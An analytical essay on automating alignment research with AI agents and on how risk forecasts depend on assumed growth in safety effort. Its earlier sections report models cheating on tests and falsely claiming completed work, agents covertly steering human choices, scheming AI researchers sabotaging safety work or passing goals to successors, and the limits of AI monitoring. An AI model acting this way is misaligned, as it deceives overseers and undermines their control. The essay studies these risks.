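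Training adds to the difficulty because developers often reward models for answers that people approve of, which removes the errors reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. Bowkis and colleagues note that today's models already make many errors on hard tasks. On coding tasks that were impossible to complete, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. People can still catch most of these errors fairly easily, but they would find it much harder to catch a subtle mistake in an argument about the goals of a system more intelligent than they are.

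Requiring human approval at the end of the process may not help much. Pistillo and colleagues describe a trial in which AI agents had covert instructions to favour a particular option, and the people they advised chose that option 86% of the time.

Defenders of the plan have two main technical replies. The first is that an AI system might learn good judgement on tasks people can check and carry it over to tasks they can't. For example, a model trained to predict the results of alignment experiments might become good at predicting whether a new system will scheme. Models do sometimes generalise in this way, but people need to know when it has happened, and they can't simply measure performance on a task they can't judge. Carlsmith hopes that researchers can understand generalisation well enough to predict it. Much of that work is experimental, so AI systems may be able to help.

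The other reply is scalable oversight. For example, two AI systems might debate a claim until they reach one disputed point that a person can settle. Bowkis and colleagues agree that this can help as long as each piece of the problem is easier to judge than the whole. But they argue that some pieces will still be hard to judge, and that existing methods have no good way to recombine uncertain pieces that depend on one another. Citing Leike, they report minimal progress on training AI systems for such tasks despite considerable effort.

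These objections are strong against handing the whole problem to AI systems, but weaker against using AI systems for the parts that people can check, which would leave human researchers more time for the rest. Human researchers working alone would also make errors, and they might not finish if the deadline is close. AI research with some undetected errors could still leave the world safer than very little research, provided that nobody takes the amount of research as proof that the next system is safe.

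Researchers can also measure how serious the problem is before they depend on the answer. Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving AI systems questions from completed research that the systems haven't seen, much as Kirgis did, and asking non-experts to supervise work that an expert can grade. They also suggest having AI systems compress a large body of research into a few new studies that preserve its lessons. People could check a few studies properly and would have fewer hidden connections to overlook.

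### A researcher with goals of its own

Bowkis and colleagues assume that the AI system doing the research is honest. A dishonest system could hold back safety work or shape its successor to share its goals. Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for scheming, call the second possibility a misalignment cycle, because each system might pass its goals to a more capable one.

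The experiments so far give mild reassurance. In Chen's study, monitors confirmed cheating in the logs of 39 of 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. Most of these agents had only rerun an unchanged model, hoping for a luckier score, and none of the cheating produced a method that the study reported. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating, and noticed that their agents tended to abandon impressive claims when the data didn't support them. But an AI system that wanted to sabotage research would have little reason to do so in a small experiment, and Chen and colleagues say their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

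Developers want to confirm that a system isn't scheming before they give it research to do. Pistillo and colleagues report that standard alignment tests recently failed to distinguish ordinary models from ones researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned. This weakens the plan from the start, because it depends on a first AI researcher that people have good reason to trust.

Later handovers also add risk. If each handover has a 5% chance of letting a scheming system through, the chance that at least one gets through in ten handovers is about 40%. Independent checks at each stage would lower that figure. Mistakes that repeat from one generation to the next would make the calculation less reliable.

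People already check little of what AI agents do. AI monitors at Anthropic flag about 100,000 records of agents' work each week. Other AI systems filter and summarise these records, and people then read about 50 of them. Automation can still make supervision faster. In one case in September, OpenAI's monitor flagged an agent within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but OpenAI took another two and a half hours to stop the run.

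Developers can make such supervision more trustworthy without assuming that the AI researcher is honest. Pistillo and colleagues propose planting flaws in the agents' work and counting how many get past both the monitors and the human reviewers. Airports test their screeners similarly, by projecting images of weapons onto X-ray screens. Some outsiders have tested the companies' automated monitors, but nobody has published a comparable test of the human reviewers.

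Another option is to use weaker AI models as researchers. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests allowing AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier, which would delay the point at which a model could sabotage the work. The drawback is that alignment researchers would also have to use the older models, unless the rule exempted them. Developers face this trade-off even without a rule, because the models that can help most with alignment are also the ones whose failures are hardest to detect.

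### Which research gains more speed

Even honest and competent AI researchers can leave the world worse prepared if they bring dangerous systems forward faster than they advance safety. If AI multiplies the speed of capability research by c and the speed of safety research by s, then:

- safety work done per step in capability = s / c × the amount done before

Outsiders can estimate c from METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributes about 80% of the increase to the use of AI, a figure it calls very uncertain. The Indian Express reports that METR is confident the increase didn't come from faster growth in the computing power used for training.

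If progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone has made capability research about 1.8 times as fast, so s would have to be at least 1.8. The speed-up surprised some specialists. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi notes that Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators of the July attack, had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, so its results may overstate the real improvement. AI was responsible for most of the acceleration, but mainly as an assistant. In a statement that ETV Bharat reproduces, McCandlish says METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

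Nobody has published an estimate of s. It depends on how much of the work AI can take over. If AI does a fraction p of the work k times as fast, and the rest continues at a human pace, the overall speed rises by a factor of:

- 1 / (1 − p + p / k)

Suppose AI can do 80% of capability research but only half of safety research, and does that work ten times as fast as humans. Capability research then runs 3.6 times as fast and safety research 1.8 times, so safety work per step in capability falls by half. More AI labour can't close this gap. Even if AI did its half of the safety work instantly, the other half would take as long as before, so safety research could never run more than twice as fast. The developer would need more human researchers for the remaining half, or AI systems with better judgement.

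The same arithmetic helps explain why employees report productivity gains so much larger than their company's progress. Anthropic employees who used its most capable internal model guessed that it made them about 12 times as productive, which METR considered very weak evidence. Even if the guesses were right, people would still have to wait for other parts of the work. Anthropic has found that Claude spends around 80% of its sessions waiting for human input. That gives the company a strong reason to hand over more decisions to AI, including the judgements that Bowkis and colleagues most want people to get right.

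There are good reasons to think capability research will gain more from automated researchers than alignment research will. A company can train a model, measure its ability and adjust the training, which is the kind of task that suited Chen's agents. Agents cannot work this way on alignment failures that nobody has yet learned to measure. Chen and colleagues also expect harder alignment failures to appear only when agents work for days at a time, so each experiment will take longer and give less information. They warn that alignment may then improve more slowly than capability.

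AI labour might still help safety research more than capability research, which depends heavily on computing power. Pistillo and colleagues cite an estimate that a company would probably make less progress than it does today if it had the world's best researchers but a hundredth of its computing power. If chips are the main limit, extra AI labour should help capability research less. Chen and colleagues ran alignment experiments that needed only half an hour on one chip, and they think a shortage of researchers' time holds such work back. AI labour could relieve that shortage at once. METR's finding weakens this argument, because AI has already made capability research much faster without any faster growth in training computation.

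A developer could offset a lower s by giving safety a larger share of AI labour. The only rough evidence about that share comes from Anthropic's sample week, when safety work accounted for 12% of the computing power used in AI-run research and 6% of that used in research overall. If the 30,000 agents were divided in the same proportion as the AI-run research, about 3,600 would be working on safety. The 12% figure may be higher because Anthropic directs its agents towards safety. It could equally be higher because safety experiments are smaller and easier to delegate, while people still manage the largest training runs.

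Outsiders haven't been able to check how companies divide computing power between safety and capability research. METR planned to verify how much Anthropic gave to safety, but Pistillo and colleagues report that the task was dropped midway through the assessment. Even a full audit would have trouble classifying research that serves both purposes. The AI Futures Project proposes that companies devote a minimum share of their computing power to safety, perhaps 5% at first and 25% later, and publish the results. Publication would leave a company little reason to disguise capability research as safety work, because its competitors would benefit from it too.

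The value of a given share also depends on when the developer uses it. AI Futures Project argues that time late in the takeoff is worth more than early time, because more intelligent AI systems can contribute more to alignment. Gan's model favours early safety work, but Gan assumes that better models make capability research up to ten times as productive for the same computing power, and that safety research gets no such gain. If safety research gained as much, a month of work near the end could achieve as much as many months at the beginning, and a late response to the danger would look much less hopeless. But people would also have the most trouble checking the research near the end, and a misaligned AI researcher could do the most harm then.

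## Whether the assumption puts the optimism in by hand

A forecaster who counts on safety work growing has to estimate how much safety research AI systems will do and whether it will come in time, though nobody knows either. Physicists say a number was put into a model "by hand" if someone chose it to make the results come out right instead of deriving it. A critic can similarly object that an optimistic forecast's low risk estimate follows from the growth in safety work that the forecaster assumed, not from evidence about AI.

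A forecaster could choose every input soberly and still publish a risk estimate that is low mainly because of one untested input. The charge that the assumption builds in the optimism therefore doesn't depend on anyone's motives, though critics sometimes attribute low estimates to wishful thinking.

### Who makes the charge

Nobody seems to have made the whole charge in print, though several people have made parts of it. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, comes closest. He was answering the philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog, who puts the chance that misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone at 2.6%, partly because people might ban the technology or shut it down after a near miss. Harms calls "We might stop, therefore my P(doom) is low" a bad take, where P(doom) is slang for a person's probability of AI catastrophe. He objects to a single figure that mixes how dangerous the technology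 is with what people will choose to do about it. He doesn't think stopping is hopeless, since MIRI's greatest hope is a global ban that gives alignment research time to catch up.

His complaint is about restraint, but it applies equally to research. Carl Shulman made the related objection that economic models with a single planner assume most of the problem away. Stefan Schubert thinks people generally underrate the response to danger, but he allowed that optimistic predictions may defeat themselves. The essay *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* suggests that forecasts of AI risk differ so much partly because some people silently assume heavy investment in safety or strict regulation and others don't, a criticism that applies to pessimists as much as to optimists.

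### How one number can decide a forecast

Imagine a forecaster who thinks the risk of catastrophe is 30% if safety effort stays at its present level and 5% if it grows enough. She doesn't know which will happen, so she gives sufficient growth a probability q and averages the two:

- headline risk = 30% × (1 − q) + 5% × q

| Chance of sufficient growth (q) | Headline risk |
|---|---|
| 0% | 30% |
| 25% | 23.75% |
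| 50% | 17.5% |
| 80% | 10% |
| 100% | 5% |

If she publishes 10%, she must think sufficient growth is 80% likely. A colleague who thinks it is 50% likely will publish 17.5%. They agree about how hard alignment is and how much good research would help, so they disagree only about q. A reader who sees only the headline figures will probably think they disagree about AI itself.

"Sufficient growth" needs a testable definition, such as ten times as many alignment researchers by 2030. If it just means enough growth to prevent a catastrophe, the 5% is optimistic by definition.

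In real disputes, people usually disagree about all three numbers at once. In 2021 Joe Carlsmith estimated at least a 5% chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070. Nate Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, agreed that the risk was at least 5% but thought that number was much too low. He disagreed about q, because he expected society to respond badly even to clear warnings, and he also thought the technical problem was harder than Carlsmith did.

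### Leaving the response unstated

The simplest fault in a forecast is failing to say what response to the danger it includes. Neither Ord nor Shah, for example, gave a figure for the risk if alignment effort stayed constant. A reader who expects a weaker response therefore can't adjust their forecasts, though the omission doesn't make those forecasts wrong.

A 2026 forecast, *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, is more open about part of this. It lists several claims that would each prevent disaster if true. One is that people would identify a misaligned AI and stop it from taking over, which the forecaster considers 30% likely. That estimate is higher than a year earlier because that year's incidents had caught the attention of AI companies and officials. Together, the claims leave a 42% risk. If the probabilities simply multiply, a reader who has no faith in this response can remove the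 claim and get a risk of about 60%.

The 17.42% in the title is harder to break down. The forecaster gives 40% of the weight to the 42% and 60% to the median superforecaster in a 2026 survey, who saw a 0.88% chance that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2050. So although the forecast is unusually explicit, most of its weight goes to a figure that, like other panel medians, includes an unknown amount of response to the danger.

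### Counting the response twice

People tend to fix the problems they can see, and a forecaster can mistake the result for evidence that the problems were easy. Suppose she would put the risk at 60% if developers never fixed anything. She notices that they have fixed most failures so far, concludes that alignment is fairly easy, and lowers her figure to 30%. Then she halves it to 15% because she expects developers to keep fixing failures. Both cuts rest on the same record. She would need separate evidence for each, such as evidence that the fixes take little work and that developers try hard to make them.

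In *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe*, Karnofsky imagines a company that makes this kind of mistake. Whenever its AI systems fake data or steal money, the company trains them not to, and the incidents become rare. One employee points to a chart of falling incidents and argues that a big enough model should never cause one. A colleague answers that the systems may only be getting better at avoiding detection, which is what has happened in the story. The chart is evidence that the company responds to visible problems, but not that the underlying problem is small. A forecaster who took it as evidence of both would be far too confident.

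Bentham's Bulldog's 2.6% shows how double counting can enter a real calculation. He multiplies five probabilities, each of which assumes that the earlier ways of avoiding disaster have failed:

| How disaster might be avoided | Chance |
|---|---|
| Nobody builds superintelligent agents | 10% |
| Ordinary training aligns them | 70% |
| Researchers find better alignment methods | 70% |
| People catch dangerous systems and shut them down | 60% |
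| AI can't defeat humanity anyway | 20% |

The remaining risk is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, or about 2.6%. A response to danger can contribute to the first (through a ban), third and fourth rows.

Harms argues that some of the evidence is also counted more than once. The third row assumes that ordinary training has failed, yet it again lists training AI systems to behave well in many environments, and catching a system while it schemes, as reasons for optimism. Harms doubts that catching a system would fix it. Catching it might instead persuade people not to build such systems or to shut them down, but the first and fourth rows already cover those outcomes.

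If removing the repeated evidence lowered the third row from 70% to, say, 40%, the risk would double to 5.2%. Harms also finds the 60% in the fourth row "insanely overconfident". For a warning to save everyone, the AI has to be frightening, and people have to notice, band together, win, and then keep the technology banned more or less permanently. At 80% for each step, the chance of all five is 33%. With 40% in the third row and 33% in the fourth, the risk comes to 8.7%, more than three times the original figure.

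Bentham's Bulldog had anticipated the objection. He said he was explicitly assuming at each stage that the others had failed, which is the correct method. He added that people also make the opposite mistake of forgetting to multiply the probabilities of everything an argument needs. Harms accepts that reasoning in stages can work, but he gives an example in which it exaggerates the danger. Someone who vaguely assigns a 99% chance of surviving AI in each of the next hundred years ends up with a 63% chance of disaster, without having thought about any particular year.

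A reader also pointed out that Bentham's Bulldog had probably used the name of one training method as shorthand for ordinary alignment methods. Harms conceded that, if so, much of his case against the second row might fail. But a broader second row would overlap even more with the third, so this reading doesn't weaken the charge of double counting.

### Treating the response as independent of speed

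Cotton-Barratt's colleagues expected far less safety work if AI came early, so a forecaster who uses the same q for fast and slow progress will underestimate the risk from fast progress.

AI companies' safety plans often rely on having time to respond. Evaluators look for precursor capabilities, weaker abilities that they expect to appear before the dangerous ones, and developers add safeguards when these are found. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) calls the gap between precursor and dangerous capabilities a "safety buffer" and warns that it may not exist, because both could appear at the same time. Evaluations also can't yet reliably predict the specific capabilities of future systems.

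Even when a buffer exists, it is measured in capability, so the time people have to respond depends on the speed of progress. Suppose the buffer covers a fourfold increase in effective computing power, which combines the amount of computation with improvements in algorithms. Developers would have 12 months to respond if effective computing power grew fourfold a year, but six months if it grew sixteenfold a year.

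If safety effort has an 80% chance of growing enough with 12 months' warning but only a 30% chance with six, halving the warning raises the headline risk in the earlier example from 10% to 22.5%, even though the technology itself is no more dangerous. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled within a year makes the shorter warning more than a remote possibility.

Faster progress might also strengthen the response if AI speeds up safety research as much as capability research, but nobody has measured whether it does.

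### Forecasts that weaken the response

Officials build dikes when they hear that a flood is likely, but may put off building if the forecast risk is low. *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* suggests that if climate scientists publish forecasts that allow for society's response, they may reduce the worry that drives that response. The essay offers this as a reason scientists often sound more alarmed in the popular media than in their papers.

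An optimistic forecast of AI risk could discourage the donors and researchers whose work it counts on. To see how much this might matter, suppose that sufficient growth has a 40% chance if everyone hears that the risk is zero, and becomes 2 percentage points more likely for each point of risk in the published forecast. With the same 30% and 5% as before:

| Published forecast | Chance of sufficient growth | Actual risk |
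|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 17.5% |
| 10% | 60% | 15% |
| 13.3% | 66.7% | 13.3% |
| 30% | 100% | 5% |

In this example, a published forecast of 13.3% remains correct after everyone has heard it, while 10% is too low because it reassures people and 30% is far too high because it alarms them. A reader of *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* pointed out that such a number always exists if the actual risk changes smoothly with the published forecast. On this view, self-defeating forecasts aren't really paradoxical, and a forecaster who understands how people will react can still publish an accurate figure.

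However, publishing the accurate figure doesn't minimize risk. In this example, a forecaster who cared only about safety would publish 30%, which would be wrong. This might work once, but people would discount her next warning, which is the damage Hanson expects from failed predictions of doom.

The strength of the reaction in the table is invented. Nobody has measured how forecasts of AI risk affect safety effort, and most forecasts of any kind have little influence. People also often know that a forecast depends on their own effort. The essay's example is the footballer Mohamed Salah, who doesn't take predictions of a Liverpool win to mean that he needn't score.

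Optimists can also explain why their estimates shouldn't reassure readers. In *Success without dignity*, Karnofsky says he doesn't want anyone to relax. He thinks the outcome is so uncertain that every bit of additional work improves the odds. Bentham's Bulldog puts the risk at 2.6%, calls running it "totally fucking insane", and urges readers to work on alignment.

Alarm doesn't always produce the right response. Harms thinks that after something like an attack with an AI-made bioweapon, governments are more likely to shut down civilian research and race one another with their own projects than to stop. If he is right, a frightening forecast could also push effort in a dangerous direction.

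### What a forecaster can reply

Constant effort is also an assumption, and it makes a forecast more pessimistic. In the example, someone who predicts a 30% risk gives sufficient growth no chance, which is a more extreme position than giving it an 80% chance. Extrapolating today's effort is the error that Schubert called sleepwalk bias, even though it may feel more neutral.

A forecast of what will happen has to include what people will do, so assuming that alignment effort will grow with the danger doesn't by itself put the optimism in by hand. A forecast of next year's road deaths similarly assumes that drivers will brake when they see an obstacle. Drivers have braked billions of times, so we know how often braking works. But nobody has yet had to align a system more intelligent than people, so this defense of the AI forecasts is only as strong as the evidence that people will respond in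 time.

Past growth in safety effort already provides some evidence for or against a prediction of future growth. The forecaster has to choose a measure of effort in advance, because staff numbers at safety organisations have grown far more slowly than the number of safety papers.

Suppose she thinks sufficient growth is 80% likely and chooses as her test whether research on deception and control doubles its share of safety papers in 2027. She gives this a 50% chance if effort is on course to grow enough and a 10% chance if it isn't. If the share doubles, her estimate for sufficient growth should rise from 80% to about 95%, and her headline risk should fall from 10% to about 6%. If it doesn't double, her estimate should drop to about 69% and the risk should rise to about 13%. If evidence can change an assumption in this way, the assumption is a prediction. The charge is much stronger against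 a forecaster who can't name any result that would lower her estimate.

Such tests only check whether effort will grow. The example also assumes that this growth would cut the risk from 30% to 5%, which counting papers or people can't confirm. In Karnofsky's story about the falling chart, the company works harder on safety but ends up in more danger than it realises. So a critic who accepts the 80% can still say that the forecaster built the optimism into the 5%.

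### Making the assumption visible

*Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* recommends conditional forecasts, which give the risk under each of several stated responses. A forecast such as "30% without more safety work and 5% with it" can remain true however people react. It also serves as both a warning and a forecast, so scientists needn't choose between the two.

Forecasters already use this method for related risks. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 leading generalist forecasters estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They then estimated how that chance would change if language models reached certain capabilities and if various protective measures were in place. Forecasters could similarly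 estimate the risk of AI catastrophe if developers devote 5% of their research computing power to safety, and again if they devote 25%.

Choosing the conditions takes work of its own. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Conditional trees*, researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters to find the events that would be most informative about the risk from AI. They report initial evidence that such interviews produce more informative questions than the usual methods. One resulting question is whether, before 2050, people will shut down an AI system because it sought power. The Institute's regular panel has also forecast when a major government will restrict the release of an AI model, according to *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. Asking the panel how such a restriction would change its estimate of the risk of catastrophe would partly show how much its headline figure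 depends on people responding to the danger.

Forecasts that are conditional on safety effort can mislead, especially if people work harder when the danger is greater, because learning that they worked hard is then also evidence of danger. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be hard or easy, and the risk at constant effort is 50% if it is hard and 2% if it is easy. Growth in safety effort would halve the risk in both cases, but it is 80% likely if alignment is hard and 20% likely if it is easy. The risk is then about 20% if effort grows and about 12% if it doesn't. A reader could conclude from these correct forecasts that safety research is harmful. A forecasting question should therefore specify growth whose cause is unrelated to the danger, such as a large unexpected bequest.

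Publishing both baselines is simpler. A forecaster gives one risk estimate that assumes constant effort and another that accounts for everything she expects to happen, and the difference is how much she expects the response to reduce the risk. Ord left out the higher, constant-effort figure because he thought it would mislead people, but it is less likely to mislead them next to the lower one. Some people will still quote only the figure they prefer.

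Separating the response can also show that a disagreement is smaller than it looked. Harms suggests replacing Bentham's Bulldog's five stages with two. People might not build superintelligence, perhaps because of a warning, or they might build it and be fine. Moving the near misses and shutdowns into the first stage leaves a risk of 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.8, or 7.2%, if people do build it. Harms considers anyone who gives less than 5% in that case overconfident or uninformed. By this arithmetic, which isn't in Harms's post, Bentham's Bulldog's estimate is above that threshold. Harms would still think 7.2% far too low, but that disagreement is about alignment rather than whether people will stop.

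Karnofsky uses "nearcasting" to avoid predicting how people will respond to the danger. He considers what would happen if transformative AI (AI powerful enough to change the world radically) arrived in a world otherwise much like today's. He suggests that estimates of the risk range from about 1% to about 99% partly because nobody knows how much safety research will have grown by the time such AI arrives, or how seriously people will take the danger. Nearcasting lets him set those questions aside and look at where present trends point. He also hopes people will repeat the exercise as the world changes and learn from how the answers shift.

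A nearcast works best for AI that arrives soon, because people will have had little time to respond. For later dates it becomes more like a forecast that holds effort constant, so it will overstate the risk if safety work grows. Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* questions a premise close to Karnofsky's, that AI will hardly change the world until developers have extremely advanced agents. On that path, most people would pay little attention to the danger. Forethought doesn't find the case for focusing on that path compelling, partly because today's systems already seem close to ones that could power important changes. If those changes come before extremely advanced agents, they could alter both the danger and people's ability to deal with it.

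The remedies address different faults:

| Fault | Conditional forecasts | Both baselines | Nearcasting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response not stated | Cured | Cured | Cured, by keeping the world close to today's |
| Response counted twice | Not cured, though separate conditions make it easier to find | Not cured, though a large gap invites questions | Mostly avoided, since it assumes little new response |
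| Response independent of speed | Cured if the conditions include speed | Not cured | Cured for early AI only |
| Forecast weakens the response | Forecast stays true, but readers may still relax | Partly cured, if people quote both figures | Partly cured, since it promises no rescue |

Double counting is the hardest problem to fix by changing what a forecaster publishes, because two figures can each look sound and still rest on the same evidence. To find it, the forecaster has to list the reasons behind each figure and check whether any reason is on both lists.
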